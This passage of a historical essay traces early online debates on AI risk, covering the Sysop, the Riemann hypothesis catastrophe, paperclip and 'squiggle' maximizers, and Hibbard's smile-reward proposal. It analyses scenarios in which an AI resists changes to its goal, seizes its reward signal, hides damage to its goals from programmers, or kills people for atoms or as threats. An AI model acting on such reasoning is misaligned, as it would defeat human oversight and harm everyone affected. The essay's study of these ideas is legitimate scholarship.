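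He calculated the 0.1 per cent by supposing that a thousand people upload themselves and fight until one is left, which gives each a one in a thousand chance. He now defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop, on the grounds that nobody knew enough to justify a figure outside it. But not knowing whether something will work is a poor reason to give it at least a 10 per cent chance, and he did not apply the same reasoning to uploading.

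Den Otter accepted the range as reasonable enough, but he didn't accept that the uploaded minds would fight to the death. Minds that clever would see how bad the odds were and agree to a truce, each knowing that the others could destroy it. Let q be the probability that they reach such a truce and all survive, and let n be the number of people who upload. Each person's chance of survival is then

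q + (1 − q)/n.

With n = 1,000 and q = 0, this gives Yudkowsky's 0.1 per cent. With q = 0.3, it gives just over 30 per cent, about the same as his figure for the Sysop. The size of the group hardly matters unless a truce is very unlikely.

On 26 March Yudkowsky granted that such a truce, once in place, might have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being stable, but he didn't believe the group would ever reach one. A mind that improves itself gets better at improving itself, so whoever was slightly ahead would soon be far ahead and wouldn't need a truce. For q to be anywhere near 0.3, everyone would have to reach superintelligence at the same time. Den Otter had suggested in 1999 that simple AIs might keep the uploads in step for a while, but he admitted that each upload would eventually act only for itself.

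### Several Sysops instead of one

If someone was going to build a Sysop anyway, den Otter wanted three to ten independent ones that would act only on majority decisions. Passenger jets and the Space Shuttle used several main computers in this way.

Yudkowsky thought that only evolved minds would find a committee more trustworthy than an individual. He argued that several minds with the same design would share the same faults, so it was better to build redundancy into one mind. This is a good argument against building ten copies, but den Otter had asked for independent minds. Even with redundancy, a single mind would also leave nobody outside it who could stop it.

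Den Otter's own theory raises another problem for his proposal. If every surviving mind sees other minds as threats, the Sysops will see each other that way, and he joked that they might begin by trying to assassinate one another. Deterrence might stop them from fighting, as it was supposed to stop his uploads, but it would not protect ordinary humans, who could not retaliate.

Brian Atkins was still defending the Sysop in August 2001. He said that matter has to come under someone's control and that he did not want to spend his life guarding against everyone else. That December Yudkowsky told the list to "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked", apparently more because the discussion irritated him than because anyone had refuted the idea.

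### Which steps hold

Den Otter's claim about survival holds for most goals that take time to achieve, unless someone else would achieve them just as well. His claim about control is less secure. Some control is necessary, but more is better only if the mind gives up nothing it cares about to get it.

Yudkowsky argued that if the Sysop's goal is to protect humans, killing them to make itself safer would defeat that goal. He compared it to an operating system, which does not shut down all its programs just because it can't trust them. The Sysop could also keep other minds from threatening it by holding them in a simulation they could not escape. If even one possible mind would survive without turning on humans, the claim that any surviving mind would do so is false.

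But the reply works only for a mind that already has some reason to want humans alive. Yudkowsky conceded this in passing when he wrote that destroying humans as a threat to the manufacture of shoes "might be" valid logic. A shoemaking machine would lock people up instead of killing them only if that took fewer resources or was safer.

Den Otter also made a more modest claim, without giving up the stronger one. On 15 March he wrote that the Sysop might lose its original instructions, through a glitch or an unforeseeable development, and that killing people might then serve whatever goal it had instead. Yudkowsky accepted that worries about other final goals were legitimate, but he rightly rejected the idea that the need to survive would by itself turn a protective mind against the people it protected.

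The advice to upload first is the weakest part of den Otter's case, because an uploaded den Otter would be, to everyone else, the kind of Power that he refused to live under. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had predicted "a snake-pit" in which each candidate would sabotage the rest, much as he had warned Crocker. That July den Otter remarked, with a winking emoticon, that it would not be very hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI.

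### Rivalry and indifference

Den Otter's superintelligence kills people because of what they might do, while an indifferent one kills them because it wants the material they are made of or something they live on top of. Either story can involve competition for resources, but humans are competitors only in den Otter's.

Den Otter makes an exception for beings who are certain to stay insignificant. His argument would therefore give a superintelligence no reason to kill humans if they could never fight back, build another AI or become superintelligent themselves, but an indifferent superintelligence could still kill them to use their atoms.

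If matter and energy were unlimited and equally easy to get anywhere, an indifferent superintelligence would have no need to take the Earth apart, but the kind den Otter described would still have a motive to kill. He said that the security problem would remain even without scarcity, and later that he was concerned less with "greed" than with "threat control".

In July 1999 Yudkowsky did mention the other possibility, an AI "using our atoms for something more useful", but he didn't develop the idea. In March 2000 a member called sayke raised the Sysop's need for resources, and Yudkowsky replied that eating humans to get the resources to make humans happy was not valid logic. That objection would not apply to a machine that wanted the resources for something other than human happiness, such as making shoes.

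Den Otter's argument does not require the superintelligence to feel fear. It only has to judge that humans are likely enough to get in its way to make killing them worth the trouble. That is somewhat at odds with his description of humans as microbes. Humans might be a real threat to a new AI while some of them were still building rivals to it, but they would be much less of a threat after it had taken control of their laboratories, though their atoms would be just as useful to it.

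## The view that humans would be used as raw material

As early as 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky suggested in a post to the Extropians list that a superintelligence might kill people merely to use their atoms. The post, "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", was about giving up some of his own hopes. Hanson had opened a two-week debate on the singularity on the list the day before, after getting written comments from 13 of the 34 people he asked (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998).

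### Spare atoms

Yudkowsky wrote that he had grown up wanting to explore the galaxy as an uploaded mind and build his own planet. After reading Vinge, he dreamed of the singularity instead, but he had begun to distrust this new dream because it suited him so well. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, so he had expected to survive and become one of them. He now thought that even ethical Powers might take people apart, even if they didn't see humans as a threat, because "simple efficiency may require it".

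The superintelligence den Otter described would kill people because they were rivals, but an ethical Power might clear them away to make room for something better, as a council might demolish a row of houses to build a hospital.

Yudkowsky gave no figures, and the list's own figures don't help him. At a million brains per cubic centimetre of computronium, six litres would have been enough to run all six billion people then alive as software. A Power could copy everyone, use the atoms of their bodies for something else, and be short of six litres. Efficiency would require it to kill people only if its ethics preferred to give even that much room to somebody better. (Not everyone on the list would have counted a copy as survival. Den Otter wrote two days later that an uploaded copy of himself would not satisfy him.)

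The idea appealed to Yudkowsky partly because he disliked it. He thought that a good philosophy contradicts the person who holds it, because it then has its own logic and doesn't just justify that person's wishes. An unwelcome conclusion is less likely to come from wishful thinking, but it can still come from other mistakes.

Yudkowsky had ended his list of dark possibilities by remarking that people might not die at all. About six hours after the post, den Otter replied, "But we can't rely on that, can we?" He objected to accepting the risk, though he did not dispute that a Power might want the atoms. He argued that because transhumanists were among the few who saw the singularity coming, they should get rich, set up a laboratory and turn themselves into the first superintelligences.

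Yudkowsky thought upgrading humans first would be too slow, and that nobody could steer the outcome anyway. He believed that what happened inside a singularity would depend far more on outside facts than on how it began. In his view, a design that held an AI to its starting instructions would have to shield it from the truth with some unstable form of insanity, and trying to control the process would probably leave the world "scoured bare". Den Otter wanted him to compare the risk of a worldwide disaster during the extra months or years it took to upgrade humans with the risk that an AI built sooner would kill everyone. He thought people should ask which route was safer rather than which was easier.

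Yudkowsky believed that starting conditions hardly matter, so his 1998 post was not a warning. If he was right, nobody could cause the catastrophe by giving a machine a bad goal or prevent it by giving it a good one. The Powers would take the atoms only if that was the right thing to do. By the following March he was less certain. In a passage Brown quotes, he weighs the possibility that even mature Powers are "sensitive to the initial conditions" against the danger of an upgraded human running amok.

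### Brown and Bostrom on the supply of atoms

That passage comes from the March 1999 thread in which den Otter argued for delaying the singularity. Yudkowsky also called the Powers' treatment of humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip" in that thread, a remark that Brown quotes.

Brown was more cheerful. He had heard plenty of frightening "What if" stories about the singularity and thought none came close to making sense. He argued that if a seed AI could become a Power quickly, it would move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He didn't claim to know what it would do next, but he could not see it "being concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

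Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, answered "Why not?" on 27 March. He argued that if the machine is better off with the atoms than without them, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead, unless people have been wise enough to make sure the machine is ethical.

A little notation makes it easier to see what Bostrom's condition requires. Let V be the amount the atoms would add to the machine's goal. Let C be the cost of collecting them, including anything better the machine could have done with the same effort and any use it has for people who are still alive. Let H be the weight that its goal gives to the people who would die. The machine takes the atoms if

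V > C + H.

For an indifferent machine, H is zero, so Bostrom's "however slightly" is correct: it is enough that V exceeds C. If H is even a little above zero, a slight advantage may not be enough. The condition also depends on C. Bostrom wrote only "if it is better off", so Brown could reply that it would not be better off.

Brown did so on 29 March, after first making a point about ethics. He expected a superintelligence to invent its own ethics early on, since everything humans had thought about the subject would seem obvious to it. He left open whether its morals would match human ones, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that the machine was more likely to be right. Its being right would not protect people, because Yudkowsky had already granted that a Power with the right ethics might take them apart. Brown's point about ethics therefore gives no reason to think that H, in the notation above,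 is large.

Brown's main argument was about speed. A machine with fairly advanced nanotechnology could turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours, and after moving into that computer it might think 10^12 times faster than a human. Moving matter on any larger scale would then seem agonisingly slow, and Brown asked how willing anyone thinking at that speed would be to wait several days.

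To a machine thinking 10^12 times faster than a human, one day would feel like about 2.7 billion years, and two days would feel longer than the Earth has existed. This matters only if the machine dislikes waiting, as a human would. If it cares only about its goal, it loses only the value of two days' progress by waiting two days, and it could send out digging machines and keep thinking in the meantime.

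Brown then considered where the machine would go, which he thought depended on physics. In his more hopeful case, it could move into some kind of "custom-engineered reality", and would do so before bothering with much of the Earth. He saw a very small chance that the move would destroy the planet as a side effect. If physics didn't allow such a move, he expected the machine to leave for whatever part of the universe best suited its projects. He thought it unlikely to stay because the suggestions he had heard all needed exotic conditions, such as those on the surface of a neutron star.

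The neutron star conflicts with the argument about speed. The nearest known ones are hundreds of light years away, so a mind that finds a few days unbearable would experience the journey as hundreds of trillions of years. The machine could slow itself down for the trip, but it could also do that while its equipment took the Earth apart.

A superintelligence could also leave the Earth and still take its atoms. Software can run in two places, so one copy could go to the neutron star while another stayed to mine the Earth. Even a machine that intended to leave altogether would need material and energy for the journey, and the Earth's would be the nearest.

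The case of the custom-made reality is harder to answer. If a superintelligence could get unlimited computing from undiscovered physics, ordinary matter might be worthless to it, and V would be zero or nearly zero. Bostrom's only reply could be that nobody knows such physics exists. Two months later, in his answer to Yudkowsky's mock examination on Jupiter brains, Brown assumed ordinary physics and found a use for a tenth of a giant planet, and then for the rest of the Milky Way. He could evidently see uses for more matter, at least when he imagined people like himself as the owners.

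### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Bostrom doesn't mention the machine's goal in his two sentences. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave it the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove or disprove since 1859. The Singularity Institute published the work, a nearly book-length guide to designing AI that would treat people well, on 15 June 2001.

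Yudkowsky tells the story in two sentences. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. To get enough computing power, the AI makes computronium out of the whole solar system, "exterminating humanity along the way". Between the request and the extermination, the AI reasons roughly as follows:

1. Its final goal is a solution to the problem.
2. More computing power would make a solution more likely, or quicker to find, so it acquires the instrumental goal of getting more.
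3. Computers are made of matter, and the solar system has a great deal of it, most of it doing no computing.
4. Some of that matter is people and the planet they live on, but the goal contains nothing about people, so their deaths don't count against the plan.
5. It carries out the plan.

The same work gives a formula for how a simple goal system makes decisions. Each final goal i has a weight d_i, and F_i(w) is the degree to which an outcome w fulfils it. The value of an action a is then

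D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × [d_1F_1(w) + d_2F_2(w) + …],

where P(w | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The system takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose that the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem with the computers it already has, and a 99.99 per cent chance if it converts the solar system, people included. If a solution is its only final goal, with a weight of 1, leaving people alone is worth 0.999 and converting them is worth 0.9999, so it converts them for a gain of 0.0009. Now add human survival as a second final goal with a weight of only 0.001, and assume that people are certain to survive if the AI leaves them alone. Leaving them alone is now worth 1.000 and converting them is still worth 0.9999, so the AI leaves them alone.

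Yudkowsky makes the same point without numbers. He writes that the extra fulfilment from converting the whole solar system "may be extremely minor", but the AI will still want it if its goals place no value on the matter's current arrangement. This condition explains why even the slight advantage in Bostrom's "however slightly" would be decisive.

He extends the argument beyond mathematics to any final goal that an AI can fulfil better with huge amounts of computing or physical power. Any such goal will give the AI a reason to take the solar system, and he lists the destruction of human bodies for computronium among the "convergent subgoals" that designers should avoid. He also sets some limits on the argument. An AI that wants to end its own existence, for example, has no reason to survive, and neither does one that has already achieved a goal that nothing can undo. An instrumental goal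 also cannot by itself override a final goal that protects people.

Human bodies would provide very little matter. Six billion people at 60 kilograms each come to about 4×10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. A machine that wanted matter would seek the whole planet, and the people on it would die whether or not it collected their atoms.

### What a "subgoal stomp" is

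Yudkowsky calls the catastrophe a "subgoal stomp", in which pursuing an instrumental goal defeats the final goal it was supposed to serve. He compares it to putting on your shoes before your socks. A Friendly AI would be working on the Riemann hypothesis only because a citizen had asked it to and it wanted to do what citizens asked. Killing all the citizens would defeat that purpose and leave nobody to receive the proof.

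Such an AI could still make the mistake by not looking far enough ahead. It might use too little computing power to check the consequences of its plan, or not know enough to see that destroying the solar system would harm the people in it. Yudkowsky proposes checking plans in layers. The AI can use quick rules of thumb while inventing a plan, but it should check the finished plan before acting. It should first judge whether the action is big enough to need careful thought. Pushing a refrigerator out of a third-floor window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. For a plan that would destroy the solar system, he suggests that counting the grams of matter affected would be enough to trigger a thorough review.

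This is a sensible precaution, though Yudkowsky himself pointed out that an AI might do something enormous through a million small decisions, each too small to trigger the check. He expected programmers to solve this problem long before any AI could hurt someone, and suggested processes that would detect large patterns among small actions.

He also thought that an AI would make fewer mistakes of this kind as it became more intelligent. An AI able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly, and programmers would see many harmless blunders in the laboratory before a deadly one. An AI that knew it might be seriously mistaken could also wait, for years if necessary, until it had better software. He allowed for one "Nightmare Scenario", in which a young self-modifying AI accidentally damages its own goals when it is too stupid to find the error but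 smart enough to hide it from the programmers.

All this assumes that the AI has a final goal that protects people, but the catastrophe can also happen because it has none. In that case, the programmers have made solving the Riemann hypothesis a final goal, perhaps the only one. They wanted the answer as part of a life that included many other things, but left those things out of the AI's goals. Yudkowsky said that doing this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought that milder versions were common among people who wanted to control AIs. These people saw flexibility as a loophole, so they proposed turning something they wanted only as a means into an absolute command.

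Strictly speaking, an AI like this does not commit a subgoal stomp, because its instrumental goal serves its final goal. The mistake is entirely the programmers', so most of the remedies don't work on it. It can count the grams and review the consequences thoroughly, and still find no conflict with its final goal. More intelligence makes it better at getting the matter without making it less willing to take it.

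Yudkowsky's remedy for this mistake is to give the AI both the request and the purpose behind it. He wanted programmers to share with it the full background they use to judge what counts as friendly. For a young AI he also proposed "ethical injunctions", rules it should never break because a decision to break one is more likely to be wrong than right. His example is never to hide anything from its programmers, and he thought the list of convergent goals to avoid could suggest other rules. But he noted that an AI that had already stopped being Friendly might not care about its injunctions either.

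Yudkowsky was optimistic about conveying the background knowledge to an AI. When a sceptic tells the Riemann story to show that some definition of friendliness is inadequate, everyone, including the sceptic, sees at once that the machine has done something unfriendly. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people have the knowledge they need, and that an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises in its design. But the AI would also have to act on that knowledge. An AI whose only final goal was to resolve the Riemann hypothesis could understand perfectly why the audience was horrified and still pursue that goal.

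### Did Marvin Minsky invent the example?

Writers often credit the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. The evidence in *Creating Friendly AI* is one sentence in the glossary, where Yudkowsky recalls first hearing "this version" from Minsky, in slightly different words. He doesn't say when or where, or whether Minsky was speaking to him or to an audience.

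This is fairly good evidence that Minsky told the story. Yudkowsky had no obvious reason to credit someone else, and he was only 21 when he published the work, so he can't have been recalling something from very long ago. It is much weaker evidence that Minsky invented the story. The phrase "this version" implies that there were others, and the glossary connects the story with bargains with the devil and with James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). Yudkowsky also says the subgoal stomp was one of the failures people asked him about most often.

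An encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, states that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, although Yudkowsky had recalled only where he first heard it. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that Minsky "once suggested" the example, but in their version the program takes over the resources of the Earth, not the solar system. They may have heard it independently, which would make them a second source for the attribution, or they may have got it from someone who had read Yudkowsky. It seems reasonable to say that Minsky told a story of this kind before the middle of 2001 and to leave open who invented it.

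### The person who asked the question

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) moved the example from the specialist literature on AI design into a general catalogue of possible disasters that would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently cripple its future. In his entry on "badly programmed superintelligence", people tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, "in the process killing the person who asked the question".

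Bostrom's example does not independently support Yudkowsky's. He refers readers to a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis, and uses Yudkowsky's vocabulary when he writes that people might mistakenly raise a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. He keeps only the case in which the programmers choose the wrong final goal, and leaves out the well-meaning AI that fails to think ahead. He also describes the choice as an ordinary mistake and does not suggest that only an idiot would make it.

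He tried to list the sudden disasters roughly in order of probability, mainly to start a discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation and someone switches it off. He ranked it above engineered diseases, grey goo and asteroids. The machine in his example is so much more capable than people that there is no war. In a note, he dismissed as extremely unlikely the version popular in the press, in which humans lose a conventional war against robots about as intelligent as they are.

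### The premises, and who denied them

By 2002 the argument had all its parts. Put together from the exchanges above, it runs:

1. A superintelligence will have the power to take the Earth apart, whatever people do to stop it.
2. Its final goal will give no weight to human life.
3. The Earth's matter or energy would serve that goal at least slightly better than leaving the planet alone, after all the costs.
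4. It will do whatever serves its goal best.

Therefore it will take the Earth apart, and people will die.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Sandberg doubted the first. In the March 1999 thread, in a passage that Brown quotes, he objected that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, and that when one group knows something, others probably know it too or are close behind. A machine surrounded by near-equals could not take over a planet unopposed. Brown had answered some of Sandberg's earlier objections in January 1999, agreeing that a sudden super-AI was not the most likely outcome. He thought it became a serious possibility only under certain conditions. For instance, people would have to build an AI that wrote software as well as a human after hardware had become much faster than the brain, but before they had made much progress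 in improving human intelligence. He guessed that such hardware would arrive between 2010 and 2020.

In March, Brown mainly disputed the third premise, because he expected the machine to have better things to do than collect atoms. He also hoped it would work out a good ethics for itself, which would make the second premise false, but he did not claim to know that this ethics would favour people.

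Yudkowsky's position on the second premise changed the most. In 1998 he rejected it because he thought the Powers would be ethical, though he accepted that people might die anyway. In 2001 he thought the premise would be true of a badly designed AI but not of a well-designed one, and he set out to explain the difference.

The superintelligence den Otter described would have a motive to kill people even if the third premise were false, so he did not need to deny any of the premises.

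None of these critics attacked the fourth premise, although the argument relies heavily on it. A machine that always does what serves its goal best will destroy a planet for a gain of 0.0009, while one that stops when it has done well enough may not. Yudkowsky came closest to doubting the premise in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that programmers would have to mess up the neat formula "considerably" to build a working mind. He meant that a real mind has limited time to think and must take shortcuts, but he still expected an AI to treat the formula as the standard it was trying to meet.

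## Paperclips, smiling faces and two accounts of what goes wrong

The Riemann example ends with a solar system full of computers working on a famous problem. List members who thought ordinary matter was wasted could take some comfort in the amount of thinking going on. In 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom each described a superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips instead. Paperclips don't think, so a galaxy full of them offered no such comfort, and nobody on the list had hoped for one.

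The new goal, making as many paperclips as possible, also has no end point, so the thousandth planet is worth as much to the machine as the first. By contrast, a machine trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis can finish the job, and because its chance of success can't exceed 1, more planets eventually add almost nothing to that chance.

### The post of March 2003

The earliest confirmed public mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He seems to have been answering someone who expected hostile AIs to have some admirable qualities. Yudkowsky said he would be less disturbed if he expected that too, but the AIs he had in mind would have nothing except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Five years earlier he had been ready to see humanity die if that produced "something greater".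 The paperclip-making AI would be more capable than people, but not greater in any way he cared about.

In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. No computer could run it, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to length *l* that take at most time *t* per step.

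Yudkowsky called AIXI-tl "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". "Hostile" here must refer to the agent's incentives rather than to ill will. Its reward is a number that arrives from outside, and an agent designed only to maximize that number has a reason to seize whatever sends it and keep people away from the controls.

The advantage of AIXI-tl over paperclips is that Hutter had published its equations, but paperclips are easier to explain. Three years later Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked to use AIXI in a book chapter, but that it needed too much space and most AI academics had trouble understanding it.

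### Bostrom's version

Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he gave at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July that year. They first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technologies. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, he wrote, but it might just as well have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", an idea he named the orthogonality thesis nine years later. He added that it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

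He returns to the example when discussing what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom expected resistance because an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has, which is also why the sand-counting machine would go on counting. The argument applies equally to a machine with a bad top goal, but in 2003 he offered it mainly as good news, because it means a friendly machine will stay friendly. He also saw it as a reason to build superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal.

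Bostrom's paper doesn't say what the programmers were trying to achieve. The factory owner who asks an AI for more paperclips appears in popular versions of the story, not in the paper. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help people survive other dangers, such as a war fought with nanotechnology.

The example later acquired an exact definition. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines it as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In the fuller version, each paperclip counts for as long as it lasts. If N paperclips ever exist and the *i*th lasts for T_i seconds, the value of a history of the universe is

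U = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_N.

U has no upper limit, so the machine will take large gambles. If all paperclips last equally long, a one-in-a-million chance of 10^20 paperclips is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10^14, so it will prefer that gamble to a guaranteed 10^13. It also has a reason to guard the paperclips it has made, because they lose value if somebody melts them down.

According to the entry on the discussion site LessWrong, an AI of roughly human intelligence with the same goal might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start making them. It would also try to become more intelligent, but only because that would help it get more paperclips. The editors write that the example works because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

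### Who thought of it first?

Yudkowsky posted his message four and a half months before the conference, but organisers usually want papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his example before 11 March. The paper appeared on his website within days of the conference. He describes the copy there now as "slightly revised", so its wording may differ from what he submitted.

Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, once for *Creating Friendly AI* and once for an experiment in which someone playing a captive AI tries to talk a human into releasing it. He credits nobody with the paperclips. A year earlier he had referred readers to Yudkowsky's work for more on the Riemann example, so he was willing to give credit. The lack of a citation for the paperclips is therefore weak evidence that he regarded them as his own, although he may have thought such a small example didn't need a source.

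Yudkowsky has tentatively claimed the paperclip idea. Asked about it on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said, "As far as I know, it's me." He said people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, probably on Extropians or SL4. He remembered it as being about losing control of an AI's utility function, which then turned out to be most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

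The words known from the March 2003 post don't fit that description, because they mention neither molecules nor a loss of control. Perhaps there is an earlier message, or Yudkowsky may be remembering details he added later. Nobody seems to have collected the reward. One forum user had an AI model search both archives, and it reported no mention of paperclips before March 2003. This is some evidence against an earlier message, but a person should repeat the search, and public archives don't cover private email or conversation.

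The idea may have come from a conversation between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which would explain why both men wrote about paperclips within a few months of each other. The LessWrong entry at first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two "circa 2003", and finally Yudkowsky's post. They had belonged to the same small circle for years, but nobody has produced a record of them discussing paperclips before either wrote about them. Who had the idea remains unknown, though on the surviving evidence Yudkowsky was the first to mention the paperclips in public and Bostrom was the first to publish the story of what the machine would do to the Earth.

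### Squiggles

In December 2018 Yudkowsky said that the paperclip example was about a superintelligence whose makers failed so badly that its goal looked random, and whose "maximum utility per gram happens to be tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip". He said it had never been about a machine that somebody told to make paperclips. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry "Squiggle maximizer" to match.

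The shapes are tiny because small ones take less matter to make. An ordinary steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10^22 atoms. If the machine's goal depends only on the number of shapes, a paperclip made of a thousand atoms is worth as much as an ordinary one. A gram of matter is enough for about 10^19 of these, so the machine would have no reason to make paperclips large enough to hold paper.

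AI researchers now have names for the two diagnoses, both newer than the example. In a failure of *outer alignment*, people give the machine the wrong goal. A failure of *inner alignment* happens when the machine acquires a different goal from the one people were aiming for. The squiggles are an inner alignment failure. Bostrom's "big mistake" in designing the goal system is usually read as an outer alignment failure, although his wording would cover much else.

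If the danger is a badly chosen goal, people can reduce it by choosing more carefully. Bostrom wanted philanthropy as the top goal, and he suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they had thought about the question for a very long time. Who chose the goal would also matter a great deal, and he warned against a machine that served only its makers.

Choosing a goal carefully is not enough if the machine ends up with a different one. Its makers could ask for a cure for cancer and still get squiggles. They would need a way to find out what goal the machine had actually acquired before it was strong enough to resist correction.

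On this view, it also matters much less who is in charge, because nobody gets the AI they wanted. In May 2003 Hibbard, a critic whose proposal is discussed below, warned Yudkowsky that companies would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build ones that valued military power. Yudkowsky replied that anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

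That message is also some evidence of what he meant by the paperclips, since he sent it only two months after mentioning them. He wrote that people who tried to impose their own values would fail because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said", which sounds like the later account. But he also said that the scary part was somebody "getting the definitions *wrong*", which sounds more like Bostrom's. AIXI-tl also fits Bostrom's diagnosis better, since it would pursue exactly the reward its equations specify. Yudkowsky probably had both kinds of failure in mind in 2003 and had not settled on terms to distinguish them.

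The argument from indifference requires only a machine whose goal gives no weight to people. Either mistake could produce such a machine, and a project could easily make both.

### Machines that love everyone

Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and wrote a column on computer visualization, argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that superintelligent machines should love all humans. He had no faith in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because every law must be interpreted, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

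He proposed to use reinforcement learning, in which a machine comes to repeat whatever brings it reward and to avoid whatever brings punishment. The plan went like this:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewards them and human unhappiness punishes them.
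3. These machines learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions also act as rewards.

Hibbard saw that this could go wrong, because a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die to raise the average. He therefore warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, and took as his model a mother who attends to whichever child needs her most. He also wanted laws requiring every such machine to love people, much as safety laws cover cars and household chemicals.

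Yudkowsky thought the plan would kill everyone. In an exchange that Hibbard (2003) quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky called the design "invariably fatal" and said he would prohibit it if he were inclined to pass regulations. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make people safe "by eliminating intelligence".

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on the risks of AI. In it he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The reasoning is the same as for the squiggles. The machine learns from examples of smiling people, but a picture of a smile may also satisfy the rule it learns. This does no harm while the machine has only real people to work with, but once it can arrange molecules, it can make an enormous number of pictures from the matter in one happy person.

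Hibbard thought this was absurd. On 5 June he replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition better than a human's, which small pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's machine had to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, sides with Hibbard on this point and describes his reaction as the majority lay opinion.

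### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the faces apart. On 6 June he wrote that people imagine an AI that looks over its code and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing. But "the AI *is* the code", so nothing separate from the code could reject it. At first the machine cannot make molecular faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers count for very little against trillions of tiny smiles.

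Yudkowsky compared this with an often-told story about the US Army, which may be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days, and the network learned to spot clouds instead. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

On 12 June Yudkowsky gave an example. People show a machine fifteen things, labelling three human smiles as good and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car as not good. After becoming a superintelligence, the machine encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. The rule "human smiles are good" picks out two of the eighteen, and the rule "smile shapes are good" picks out five. Both rules fit all fifteen labels, so people cannot tell from the labels which rule the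 machine has learned.

There are 2^18, or 262,144, logically possible ways to sort the eighteen new things into good and bad, and all of them agree with the labels on the old ones. A machine can detect every difference among the eighteen and still need something else to determine which differences matter. People supply this without noticing. They know, without needing a label, that an actor's smile in a toothpaste advertisement is poor evidence of joy.

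In his best reply, on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out that people agree on most classifications, as they must to understand one another. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that if a sufficiently intelligent machine is rewarded for agreeing with people while it learns to classify, it will learn to agree with them. He had already moved in this direction in a 2004 paper, in which the machine keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognises approve or correct what it learns.

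This answers part of the objection. The 262,144 possibilities are not equally likely, because a machine that learns from a great deal of human judgement will tend towards human categories. A machine that keeps asking also has a chance to correct its early mistakes, which the hard-wired machine of 2001 lacked.

But the revised plan has the same problem, because the machine must classify human agreement correctly. Yudkowsky suggested that it might fill space with molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could answer that nearly everyone knows a loudspeaker isn't a person, but the machine would know that too, and could predict precisely what people would say about the loudspeakers. That knowledge would change its behaviour only if its reward depended on what people would say, rather than on whatever it had learned to count as approval.

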